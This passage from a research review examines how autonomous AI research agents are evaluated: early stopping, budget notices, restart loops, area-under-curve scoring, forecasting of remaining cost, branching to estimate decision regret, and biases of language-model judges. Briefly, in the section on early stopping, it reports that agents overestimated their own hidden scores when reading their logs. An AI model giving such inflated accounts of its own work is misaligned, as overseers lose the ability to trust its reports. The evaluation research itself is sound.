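| Kimi K3 | 5 h 9 min | 12 of 20 | 1.13 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 h 26 min | 14 of 20 | 1.28 times |
| Seed Evolving | 5 h 42 min | 10 of 20 | 1.09 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6 h 29 min | 12 of 20 | 1.28 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6 h 53 min | 14 of 20 | 1.21 times |

The two agents that worked for the shortest time had the highest success rates. The comparison is weaker for Opus because the provider's safety rules blocked it on 10 of the 20 tasks.

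These figures don't show that the two agents stopped at the right moment. A stronger model may find good changes sooner and still have more to find. Wu and colleagues also scored each result on a scale where 0.5 means no improvement and 1 means reaching an estimated limit of the hardware. Astra averaged 0.667, which on a single task would mean closing half the gap in running time between the baseline and the limit, so some improvement probably remained. The researchers think the agents might have gained more by continuing after their first success. Each agent made one attempt per task, and nobody tested the same agent with a longer or shorter budget.

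The share of time an agent uses also depends on the task. Opus 5.5 used 75% of its time in *OWE-Bench* and 43% here. To show that it stopped too early, a researcher would need to continue the work from where it stopped and see whether the result improved enough to justify the extra time and compute.

### Why agents stop early

Agents may stop early because they expect work to take as long as it would take a person. An agent that thinks its next change needs an hour will stop with 50 minutes left, even if the change would take only ten. Forecasts in *AgentTime* were usually too long, and Opus often gave a lack of time as its reason for stopping in *OWE-Bench*. But if Opus's overestimate were the same whatever the limit, it would always stop with about the same number of minutes left. When its limit was halved, it stopped with 60% to 67% as many minutes left, compared with the 50% expected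 if the time left were proportional to the limit. Overestimating the next step may contribute, but Opus also seems to scale its plans to the limit.

Training could also be a cause. If developers reward a model for completing tasks and rarely for improving a finished result, the model may learn to stop once it has something valid. Doubling the time limit on the aircraft task didn't change how long GLM-5.3 worked, which fits this explanation. But GLM-5.3 may simply have stopped because it had no test flights left, since it used its 12 flights at the same pace under either limit and stopped about 16 minutes after the last. All the models in *OWE-Bench* ran in the same scaffold, so the differences between them probably come from the models. Only a comparison of models trained with different rewards could show which part of the training is responsible.

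A misread deadline is easier to check for, because the agent's transcript usually shows how it interpreted the time. The agent that applied its training limit to the final evaluation made this mistake, but misreading doesn't explain the main cases here. Opus 5.5 read its deadline correctly at the start, and Opus 4.5 regularly checked the remaining time in *PostTrainBench*.

Agents may also overestimate their own work. When the fourteen models in the main *OWE-Bench* comparison read their own logs after their attempts, all of them overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. In Weitzman's example with a cost of 0.02, an agent that believes its score is 0.85 would stop. If its true score is 0.65, another try would be worth about 0.061, three times its cost. The error matters less if the agent overestimates its future tries by the same amount. Cole and colleagues describe an Opus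 agent that stopped compressing a database script about an hour early because it believed there was little left to gain. It had not tested its solution on larger, unfamiliar workloads. The agent that Bakouch kept restarting stopped because it thought the record was too hard to beat, not because it thought its own work was nearly perfect.

The agent's stated reason for stopping can help separate these explanations, but it may not be the real reason. It is better evidence when the agent's behaviour changes to match it. Opus's statements about time are fairly convincing because changing the time limit changed how long it worked.

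### Longer limits, notices and restarts

Opus 5.5 clearly did better when told it had a longer time limit, but stating a longer limit had no effect on GLM-5.3. The stated limit also has to be real. If a designer told Opus that it had eight hours and cut it off after four, about a fifth of its aircraft attempts and a sixth of its storm-surge attempts would still be running. An agent that spreads its work over the longer period may also have a weaker solution at the cut-off.

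Another option is to tell the agent regularly how much of its budget remains. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) did this while comparing two ways of controlling an agent. In the simpler design, called direct control, the model chose each action in one step from the full history. In meta-reasoning, it worked through four stages: assess progress, propose next steps, compare their value with the remaining budget, and instruct the helper agents that did the work. Both designs had the same helpers and the same limit on model calls.

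With both direct control and meta-reasoning, the agent received a notice each time it had used another tenth of its calls. At nine tenths, it received an instruction to finish on that turn. The limit on ProgramBench's program-rebuilding tasks was 1,200 calls. GPT-5.5 scored 63.7% with direct control, using only about 18% of those calls, and 71.5% with meta-reasoning. Across the three models Dahal and colleagues tested, meta-reasoning used between 89% and 101% of the calls.

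The study had no comparison without budget notices, so it doesn't show that they are useless. An agent that stops after 18% of its calls will also have seen only one notice. Notices at fixed fractions of the budget mostly reach agents that already work for a long time. To help an agent that stops early, the scaffold would have to show it the remaining budget when it tries to submit.

Factors other than planning may contribute to the advantage of meta-reasoning. On the study's text-only tasks, the instructions for the assessment stage tell the model to continue by default and warn it against stopping too soon. These instructions could make the model use more of its budget without improving its judgement. The two designs also differed in how they stored and retrieved earlier work.

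Using more of the budget did not guarantee a better result. When Dahal and colleagues raised the limit for Opus 4.8 under direct control from 400 calls to 1,200, the model roughly doubled its calls from 376 to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. At the 400-call limit, Opus 4.8 scored lower with meta-reasoning (56.6%) than under direct control (62.7%). Meta-reasoning also did worse than direct control on chess problems, and a preliminary look at the records suggests that extra checking sometimes led the agent to abandon a correct answer.

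A finish instruction addresses the opposite problem, running out of budget before submitting. In this study, if the agent ignored the instruction, the software submitted the latest output from a helper, which might not have been the best. A better default would be to submit the last version the agent had marked as its choice.

A restart loop sends the agent back to work whenever it stops early. This uses up the time, but the agent may only repeat itself. The extra 12 hours in *ResearchGym* did not improve results, and the extra hour in *OWE-Bench* added half a point. Those agents had already worked for a long time, so a restart might help more after an early stop. Bakouch's instruction to explore a new direction is likely to be more useful than a plain order to continue. A restart should keep the existing submission, give the agent the remaining budget and ask for its best untested idea.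 If the agent can't name one worth the time and compute it would take, the loop should let it stop.

### Whether assisted results measure the agent's judgement

These aids affect the stopping decision in different ways. With a clock or budget notice, the agent has more information but still decides when to stop. An instruction to continue by default makes stopping less likely. A loop that restarts the agent until the deadline removes the agent's decision about when to stop, so the share of time used reflects the loop rather than the agent. The agent still chooses how to spend the extra time, and those choices affect its score.

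Assisted results are still valid. They measure how well an agent and a restart loop work together, which a company needs to know if it plans to run the agent that way. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent can manage a project alone needs to see where it stops without help. The unspent budgets in the shadow evaluations show this, and a restart loop would have hidden them.

The *PostTrainBench* leaderboard lists its prompted entries separately from unprompted ones. A benchmark could measure both kinds of result in one attempt by saving the submission when the agent first chooses to stop, then restarting the agent. The saved submission would show what the agent achieved on its own judgement, and the final one would show what it achieved with help. The agent should not know in advance that it will be restarted, or it may treat its first stop as a pause.

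Even an unassisted result depends on the stated time limit, so Cole and colleagues treat the limit as part of the test. An agent's rank at eight hours may differ from its rank at two or sixteen.

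## Scoring the whole record of progress over time

A final score records only an agent's result at the deadline. An evaluator can instead time-stamp every submission and plot the best score so far against the hours or money spent. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which draws on 13 public sources of such curves, describes long flat stretches with rare jumps.

### The area under the curve

To rank agents by their curves, evaluators often reduce each curve to the area beneath it. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark that the company published in September 2026, defines this as

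area = (r₁Δt₁ + r₂Δt₂ + … + rₙΔtₙ) / T

where rᵢ is the hidden-test reward the agent held during interval i, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval and T is the total time. At each moment, the agent holds the submission with the best validation score so far. Its hidden-test reward can therefore fall if it switches to a version that only looks better.

Suppose two invented agents work for 24 hours and score 0 until their first submission.

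| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | 0.5 at hour 2 | 0.3 at hour 1 |
| Later improvement | none | 0.6 at hour 12 |
| Area | (0.5 × 22) / 24 = 0.458 | (0.3 × 11 + 0.6 × 12) / 24 = 0.438 |
| Final score | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A has the larger area, but B has the higher final score. The area equals the average score a user would get by stopping the agent at a random moment in the 24 hours. This measure suits someone who uses each improvement immediately or may need the result at any time. B is better for someone who needs the result only at the deadline.

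The ranking by area also depends on when the measurement ends. B has the larger area for the first three and a half hours, and A has the larger area after that. But if both agents kept their last scores, B would overtake A again after hour 29.

*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* divides the area by the final score to separate how quickly an agent improves from how high it finally scores. This ratio is 0.92 for A and 0.73 for B. It should be reported with the final score, because an agent that submits something poor in the first minute and never improves it would get a ratio of almost 1. The paper also compared search methods on a real task, speeding up an encryption program. A greedy search reached the best final result through long refinement, but beam search, which keeps only the strongest candidates after each round, improved faster and had the larger area.

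An evaluator can also choose a target score and measure how long the agent takes to reach it. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) set 100 open-ended scientific problems with a 12-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. They passed the expert level within two hours on average. This measure ignores any progress after the target. It also produces no result for attempts that never reach the target, so the evaluator has to report those separately.

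### What AutoResearchExam found

AutoResearchExam has 29 machine-learning research tasks, each with a 24-hour limit. All agents use the same scaffold and can submit as often as they like. After each submission, they see a validation score and the time left, but never the hidden-test score. To average results across tasks, Bespoke Labs converts each task's metric to a reward scale on which a trivial baseline gets 0 and a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5.

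GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and had the higher average reward for about the first three hours. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead after that, but it did not overtake Astra on area until about hour 22, because the area still included Astra's early lead. In a 20-hour test, Astra would have ranked first on area. Fable's lead at the end was narrow, so it is more accurate to describe the two agents as close overall, with different strengths.

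Many attempts were still improving after hour 12, including about 79% of those by Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, and about 76% of those by Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6.

Bespoke Labs also sampled 200 rounds of work per model and had a language model label each one. A round counted as tuning-only if it changed the settings of an existing method without introducing a new method or a substantive fix.

| Model | Tuning-only rounds | 95% interval |
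|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 49–62% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 47.5% | 42–53% |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.0% | 30–43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.5% | 22–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.0% | 22–33% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 23.5% | 19–29% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 13–23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5% | 5–11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0% | 5–11% |

The intervals cover only sampling error, not mistakes by the model that did the labelling. The figures may also undercount tuning by the two Claude models, which sometimes tested several variants on local validation data before submitting, rather than in separate rounds. Sol submitted very often, and Bespoke Labs thinks it probably did less tuning between submissions. The table is therefore weak evidence that Sol spent eight times as much of its effort on tuning as Fable.

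Models that submitted more often did not tend to get better results. The correlation between a model's average number of submissions and its average area was −0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models.

Bespoke Labs designed the tasks, ran the agents and published the results itself. According to its *Introducing AutoResearchExam*, it released its scaffold on 15 September 2026 so others can repeat the tests. In the company's own check on five tasks over 12 hours, Opus 5 and Sol kept their order when they ran in Claude Code and Codex.

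### How the scoring rules affect the area

An agent can gain a lot of area just by submitting its first valid solution sooner. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of related tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from earlier tasks, while another started fresh every time. The table shows how many more points the first copy scored than the second, on a scale of 0 to 100.

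| Model | Gain in area | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Kimi K3 reached a valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with its memory than without it. In a 30-minute task, an agent that reaches a score of 70 nine minutes earlier gains 21 points of area under its score curve, even if it never improves on that score. Qin and colleagues then measured each curve from its first valid solution and subtracted that solution's score. All five gains from memory became negative. Memory had helped the agents start sooner or from a better solution, but there was no sign that it made their later search more effective. Most of these comparisons used one pair of attempts per task.

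This measure also gives less credit for careful preparation. In the earlier example, the agent's last full run would raise its expected final score by 0.010 if it ran six pilots first, or by 0.004 if it skipped them. The pilots delay the gain from minute 370 to minute 430. If a gain counts as soon as training ends, both plans add about 0.001 to the expected area over 480 minutes. An agent that expects to be scored on area would therefore have little reason to run the pilots.

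The conversion from raw scores to rewards can also affect who wins on area. If it had given B's second submission 0.65 instead of 0.6, B would have won on area as well, with the same work. Changing the conversion can't alter who wins on final score within a single task, provided better raw scores still get higher rewards, but it can alter averages over several tasks.

Evaluators also differ in what they put on the horizontal axis. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* counts evaluations, so an agent isn't penalized for thinking for an hour between them. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses the running time of the agent that does the work and excludes the time taken by the controller that directs it. A system with a slow controller would look worse if the axis showed total elapsed time.

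Averages can also hide how widely an agent leads, because a large lead on a few tasks can outweigh small deficits on many. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) therefore supplements its average curve with one showing how many of the matched attempts its agent leads at each moment.

### Giving the same task several limits

In a budget sweep, the evaluator sets the same task at several limits, with separate attempts at each. This uses more compute than plotting a curve from a single attempt. Attempts at two, four and eight hours take up to 14 hours per repetition, while the curve needs only the eight-hour attempt. But the early part of that curve comes from an agent working to an eight-hour limit. Astra's lead at hour three of AutoResearchExam therefore doesn't prove it would win a three-hour test. OWE-Bench did set separate limits, though, and it also found Astra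 ahead of a Fable model at short limits and behind at long ones.

*TML-Bench* is a small example of a sweep. Ten open-weight models attempted four Kaggle competitions at limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, and the benchmark reports the median of five successful attempts for each combination. That gives 40 curves of three points each. In 23 of them, the score never got worse as the limit rose. If extra time made no difference, noise would put three scores in rising order only about one time in six, so more time probably did generally help. The gain was sometimes small, as in the competition to predict which bank customers would leave, where the best median rose from 0.9267 at the shortest limit to 0.9280 at the longest, on a measure with a maximum of 1.

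The benchmark's design makes the effect of time hard to isolate. The instructions changed with the time limit, and the 1,200-second version focused on one method, XGBoost. The scores also leave out failed attempts, so a model that often runs out of time at 240 seconds can still have a good median score at that limit. The benchmark reports success rates separately.

Another problem with the benchmark's averages across competitions is that scores are normalised separately at each limit, with the best model given 1 and the worst 0. A model's normalised score can therefore rise with the limit because the worst model did worse, even if the model's own predictions did not improve. The count of 23 avoids this because it uses the original scores.

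Larger sweeps have produced different results on whether agents keep improving in longer sessions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system was still improving at the largest budget, but the gains slowed. Longer sessions improved results faster than extra independent attempts only up to a point, which varied by system and task. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance plateaued in longer sessions across the ten models it tested. The two studies used different tasks and agents, so a plateau found in one setting is a poor guide to setting the session limit in another.

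Varying the time limit can also show when an aid is useful. Qin and colleagues repeated one series of tasks with limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Keeping earlier files and history helped less as the limit grew, in both area and final score, probably because an agent starting afresh had more time to catch up.

### When the evaluator's limit hides ability

If an agent is still improving when the evaluator stops it, its score is only a lower bound on what it could do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this matters on seven benchmarks. They raised the token limits, summarised old context so that models could work for longer, and let models submit repeatedly. The table covers their main experiment, which tested six models on five of the benchmarks. Where published limits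 vary, the table uses the highest.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

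The usual limits missed large gains on the first two benchmarks and very small ones on the others. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when tokens increase from 1 million to 10 million. The more generous published limits already capture some of that gain.

The effect was large in cybersecurity. AISI estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from extra tokens, so the estimated trend of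 progress over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

These results may overstate what a research agent would gain. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved from the first correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission in attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. A research agent also has to choose which result to submit. The scores at smaller limits may also be too low, because they come from the early parts of long attempts rather than from separate attempts.

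Joel Becker, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, argues that the problem is widespread. By adequate labour he means letting an agent continue until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task. He and his colleagues had expected agents' results on RE-Bench to level off as they added more attempts, but the results kept rising. Single long attempts usually did level off.

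He gives examples from three other benchmarks:

- On PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long.
- On WeirdML, a person would need a few hours per task, worth hundreds of dollars, while an agent spends at most a few dollars.
- On PostTrainBench, several agents stop hours before the limit.

In the first two cases, a larger budget might well raise the agents' scores, but this is Becker's prediction, not a test result. In the third, the problem is that the agents chose to stop. An evaluator can tell the two problems apart by recording whether each attempt reached the limit or the agent chose to end it.

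### What a curve leaves unexplained

An agent can have a high curve because its code worked the first time, its first idea was good or it chose its experiments well, and the curve has the same shape in each case. A test in AutoResearchExam suggests how much the idea alone can matter. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons from earlier attempts into one sentence and gave it to agents as a hint for a short attempt of 200 turns. The rewards below are averages over 22 tasks.

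| | Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short attempt, no hint | 0.441 | 0.403 |
| Short attempt with hint | 0.547 | 0.447 |
| Full-length attempt, no hint | 0.592 | 0.449 |

One sentence gave Opus about 70% of the gain from a full-length attempt and gave Muse nearly all of it. An agent that happened to think of the same idea at the start would have a much larger area under its progress curve, even if it managed the rest of its time no better.

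The second *FML-bench* study, which compared six search strategies, also measured the area under the progress curve. This area had a correlation of 0.78 with the final result, partly because a curve that ends high usually has more area beneath it. Strategies that beat the baseline sooner also tended to finish higher, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.29. Zou and colleagues found no significant link between the final result and either the step at which an agent reached its best score or the share of its gains that came in the second half of the run.

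The time of the last improvement therefore doesn't measure how good an attempt was. In that study, the simple Autoresearch strategy reached its best validation score at step 91 of 100 on average, the latest of the six, and almost tied for first place. The first version of the AI Scientist reached its best at step 49, the earliest, and finished near the bottom. But a late improvement can come either from an agent that used its time well to the end or from one that wasted the first 90 steps.

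The share of the budget used has the same weakness. Agent A in the invented example made no progress after hour 2. It may have stopped then, spent the remaining 22 hours on sensible experiments that failed, or spent them repeating the same run. Evaluators usually carry the last score forward when an attempt ends early, so A's area is 0.458 in all three cases. To judge whether A should have stopped at hour 2, an evaluator would need to know which experiments A could still have run and how much improvement to expect from each.

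## Scoring single decisions apart from the outcome

A sound decision can end badly. In the earlier pivot example, switching was right because its expected gain was 0.010, against 0.005 for persisting, but it had a three-in-four chance of gaining nothing. An evaluator who looked only at results would usually mark this decision as a mistake.

A fairer grade is the decision's regret, which is the expected result of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. Both expectations use the information available when the agent decided. In the example, persisting has a regret of 0.005 and switching has a regret of zero, whether or not the chosen method succeeds.

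The information available to an agent should include whatever it could easily have found out. The *ResearchGym* agent that waited on a crashed run believed the run was still training, but it could have looked for new checkpoints in seconds. The evaluator should grade the decision to wait as if the agent had looked. For a check that takes longer, the evaluator can use the value of information to judge whether the agent should have made it.

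In a real attempt, nobody knows the true chances of success. An evaluator can instead compare the agent's forecasts with what happened, run each option repeatedly from the same point, or ask an expert to judge the decision from the log.

### Testing the agent's forecasts

*BAGEN* tests whether a model can predict, partway through a task, how many more resources it will need and whether it can still finish. The agent first does the task without a budget limit, while software logs the resources used in each turn and the final outcome. The researchers then show the same model the log up to a given turn, along with the budget and the amount used so far. The model gives lower and upper bounds for the amount it still needs, or answers "impossible" if it predicts that it can no longer succeed within the budget. The researchers repeat this for every turn except the last. Because the model makes its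 forecasts after the run, the tokens it uses for them don't add to the amount it is predicting.

For an attempt that succeeded, let R be the true remaining cost and let the forecast run from L to H. The score is

score = 1 − (H − L)/R if R lies between L and H, and 0 otherwise.

The score can't fall below zero, and an answer of "impossible" also gets zero. Suppose the true remainder is 1,000 tokens. A forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, while a narrower forecast of 900 to 950 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000.

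This formula can reward intervals that are too narrow to plan with. Suppose the number of tokens remaining is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 1,500. A forecast covering that whole range is always right but scores only 0.09 on average, while a forecast of 1,000 to 1,500 is wrong half the time and averages 0.30. An evaluator should also report how often the intervals contain the actual number of tokens.

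The study tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models solved box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), answered questions by searching for documents (Search-R1), fixed software issues (SWE-bench) and ran a simulated business with limits on money, time and storage space (Warehouse). None of these tasks is machine-learning research. The models ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so they might forecast better at higher settings.

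In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of the shift towards predicting failure came in the last fifth. More information about an attempt did not always improve the forecasts. On Sokoban, Gemini's success-or-failure forecasts scored 21.9 points higher across all turns than on the first turn, while Qwen's on SWE-bench scored 12.5 points lower.

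A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple calculation. In Warehouse, the researchers compared the models' forecasts with a rule that assumed resource use would continue at the same rate. The models usually predicted storage use better than the rule did, but the rule was often about as good at predicting how much money they would spend. An agent that can read a training run's speed from its log can use an equally strong rule.

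The models that did best at a task were not always the best forecasters. On Search-R1, Opus had the highest success rate (75.8%), but its intervals contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. The paper reports a weak correlation of about 0.35 but attributes it to three different pairs of measures. The figures in its results table give about 0.44 for task success and interval accuracy, 0.45 for task success and feasibility forecasts, and 0.33 for the two kinds of forecast. The first two correlations can cover only 15 combinations, because Warehouse has no success rate. Task skill and forecasting may therefore be somewhat more closely related than the paper suggests, though 15 points are too few to be sure.

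### Stopping when the agent forecasts failure

The researchers also worked out what would have happened if each attempt had ended the first time the model forecast "impossible". The last column of the table counts "impossible" forecasts on attempts that later succeeded.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed attempts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 183 of 2,776 forecasts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 63 of 2,266 |
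| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 76 of 2,294 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 190 of 3,909 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 50 of 2,234 |

The paper reports that this rule lowers the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but doesn't break this down by model. The false-alarm rates also seem too low, because the totals appear to include forecasts on failed attempts, where "impossible" is correct. In Warehouse, GPT-5.2 raised 176 false alarms in 1,279 forecasts, or 14%. The researchers had set the targets so that half the attempts would fail, so the rate on successful attempts was probably about 28%. Because a single false alarm ends an attempt, the share of otherwise successful attempts lost could be higher or lower than 28%, depending on how the false alarms are spread across attempts.

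The rule worked better on SWE-bench, the environment closest to research engineering. It saved 7% to 51% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, and the five models produced no false alarms in 512 forecasts.

Training improved the yes-or-no forecasts far more than the intervals. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right only 25.5% of the time about whether it could still solve a Sokoban puzzle. Training on worked examples raised this to about 90%. For one version of the model, reinforcement learning then raised the share of intervals containing the true cost from 37% to 47%. Without the worked examples, reinforcement learning failed, and the model either answered "impossible" every time or gave answers in an invalid format.

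A model can raise its share of correct intervals by making them wider. When the researchers trained the model to allow 1,000 tokens on either side, its intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time or more, but their midpoints were typically off by around 170%. Models trained in one environment also kept only 17% to 36% of their reward in another, so training on puzzles would probably do little to improve forecasts about machine-learning experiments.

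Research tasks also have no natural finishing point, because the score can usually go higher. *BAGEN* solved the same problem in Warehouse, where more cash is always better, by assigning a target to each attempt. In the invented task, an evaluator could similarly ask at minute 200 whether the agent can still reach 0.72 by minute 450, and how many more minutes it will need.

### Running every option from the same point

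An evaluator can estimate regret more directly by branching. They save everything at the moment of the decision, including the files, trained models, conversation and time remaining. Several copies of the agent then continue from that point, some following one option and some the other, and the evaluator compares the average results of the two options.

All the copies must start from the same state. *Software World Models* (2026) points out that if the records contain only one action from each state, a difference in outcomes may come from the states rather than the actions. For example, agents may pivot mostly when their method is already failing, so a simple comparison would make pivoting look worse than it is.

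Suppose an agent in the invented task decides after three hours to persist with its method. The evaluator makes ten copies that persist and ten that switch, and lets each use the remaining five hours. The persisting copies average 0.63 and the switching copies 0.67. The standard deviation in each group is 0.04, which is larger than the variation between seeds because the copies also make different choices later on.

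The estimated regret is 0.67 − 0.63 = 0.04. With 10 branches per option and a standard deviation of 0.04 between branches, its standard error is 0.04 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.018, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.005 to 0.075. The agent probably made a mistake, but its size is very uncertain. The 20 branches use 100 GPU-hours, over twelve times as much as the original attempt. Detecting a regret of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 250 branches per option and 2,500 GPU-hours, so this method suits only high-stakes decisions.

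Noise also makes regret look larger than it is if the evaluator uses the same branches to pick the best option and to measure how much better it is. With two equally good options and ten branches each, the estimated regret would average about 0.007, even though the true regret is zero. To avoid this, the evaluator can use half the branches to pick the better option and the other half to measure the difference.

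### Published uses of branching

No published study appears to grade a machine-learning agent's decisions in this way. The closest work, *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), uses branches to improve an agent's results. It tested agents on 13 long research and engineering tasks. At one third and two thirds of the budget, its software copied the agent's files into four branches and cleared the conversation history. Each branch received about 6% of the budget, and the agent continued from the branch with the best score.

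This raised the average score to 0.78 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.54 for the best of four separate attempts and 0.47 for a single attempt with the same total budget. Clearing the history contributed to the gain. On 11 of the tasks, branching alone scored 0.57, while branching with a cleared history scored 0.71. This supports the earlier suggestion that an agent's accumulated context can keep it on its current path.

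In each round, two of the four branches also received an instruction to choose a different approach. These branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 53%. The result doesn't show that persisting and switching are equally good, because the other two branches were also free to change approach, and a new method may need more than 6% of the budget to overtake the old one. Cai and colleagues report which branches won but not the average score under each instruction, so regret can't be estimated from their results.

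Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, did force both options of a single decision, though a much simpler one. A coding agent either saved its progress at a certain point or skipped the save, then had to recover from a failure. Across 12 software tasks and 106 branches, the first save cut recovery time by 100 seconds on average, while a second save one step later brought no measurable benefit. For the second save, the noise at any single decision (15.0 seconds) was about as large as the measured effect (14.4 seconds), even though these branches took minutes rather than hours.

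Evaluators can also compare an agent's decisions with a simple fixed rule. In *A Score Is Not a Policy*, Chadha (2026) studied a small reasoning model with a controller that decided when to keep or replace the plan guiding the model's work. In three separately trained versions, accuracy with the controller's timing was 2.05, 0.34 and 0.06 percentage points lower than with the best fixed schedule. Chadha picked that schedule after seeing the results, which favours it slightly. One controller varied its timing widely from problem to problem without improving accuracy. In the invented task, the fixed rule might be to switch after two full runs below the baseline. An agent that does no better than this rule isn't showing useful judgement, even if it explains its pivots carefully.

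Comparing existing records takes fewer resources but gives weaker evidence. Yan and colleagues counted how often people and agents in Kaggle competitions changed direction, defined as changing the main model, data representation, objective or validation method. People changed direction in 25% of edits, Codex in 9% and another system, MLEvolve, in 58%. When the code was in a similar state, people still changed direction about three times as often as Codex.

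MLEvolve pivoted more often than people did, but its pivots were followed by less improvement. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three steps after a pivot as +1 if it improved the result and −1 if it made it worse. The average was 0.089 for people and −0.008 for MLEvolve. This method grades a decision partly by its outcome, and two contestants with similar code may differ in skill or time left. The scores can suggest which decisions are worth branching, but they can't measure the regret of those decisions.

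### Judging decisions from the log

Expert judges can assess decisions that would take too much compute to test by running the alternatives, and they can explain what the agent overlooked. They need a record of the options as they stood at the time. *AIM* (2026) describes a research system that requires the agent to state whether it is exploring or building on existing work, both when it chooses between groups of ideas and when it works within a group. The agent bases these choices on explicit estimates of how promising the ideas look. Judges can grade a log of these choices and estimates.

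The main danger is hindsight. A judge who knows that an attempt failed can easily find warning signs that were no clearer at the time than many false alarms. The evaluator can reduce this by hiding the ending:

1. Choose the decisions by a rule set in advance, such as every point at which a full run ends. Include successful and failed attempts, or the judge will be able to guess the outcome.
2. Cut the log at the decision. Remove later files, the final score and the name of the model.
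3. Ask the judge to estimate the chance of success and likely gain of each option before seeing what the agent chose.
4. Reveal the agent's choice and reasons, and ask for a grade.

An evaluator can check for hindsight bias by showing two groups of judges the same decision, with a good outcome for one group and a bad outcome for the other. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' average grades comes from the outcome. Nobody seems to have published such a test on judges of research agents.

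Other irrelevant information does affect language-model judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. The judge that had received a false warning from a supposed expert gave the work 0.70, and the other gave it 0.99. If a claim that the judge has just disproved can lower its grade, a true report of failure might well do the same. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes another risk, that judges may prefer longer records even when the extra steps add nothing. This would penalise agents that rightly stop early.

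A judge can also seem better at spotting mistakes than it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct records of a customer-support agent and showed a language-model judge only the request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not see them, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of those records. It must therefore have been flagging sound work as well. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the original, correct records from its rate on the altered ones. To test a judge of research decisions, an evaluator could replace a sound decision with a clearly bad one and see how much the grade falls.

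Model judges also struggle to find which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best result was about 14%, though newer models may do better. Hiding the outcome from human experts doesn't prevent hindsight if they already know the answer to the research question, as the reviewers in the shadow evaluations did. It is better to choose experts who know the field but haven't solved the problem.

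### Luck and differences in skill

Luck affects how replayed forecasts score because each attempt has only one recorded ending. If an agent has a 70% chance of finishing and fails, its forecast of success looks wrong. An evaluator can instead ask for a probability and check whether about 70% of the attempts given a 70% chance succeed, though this check requires many attempts.

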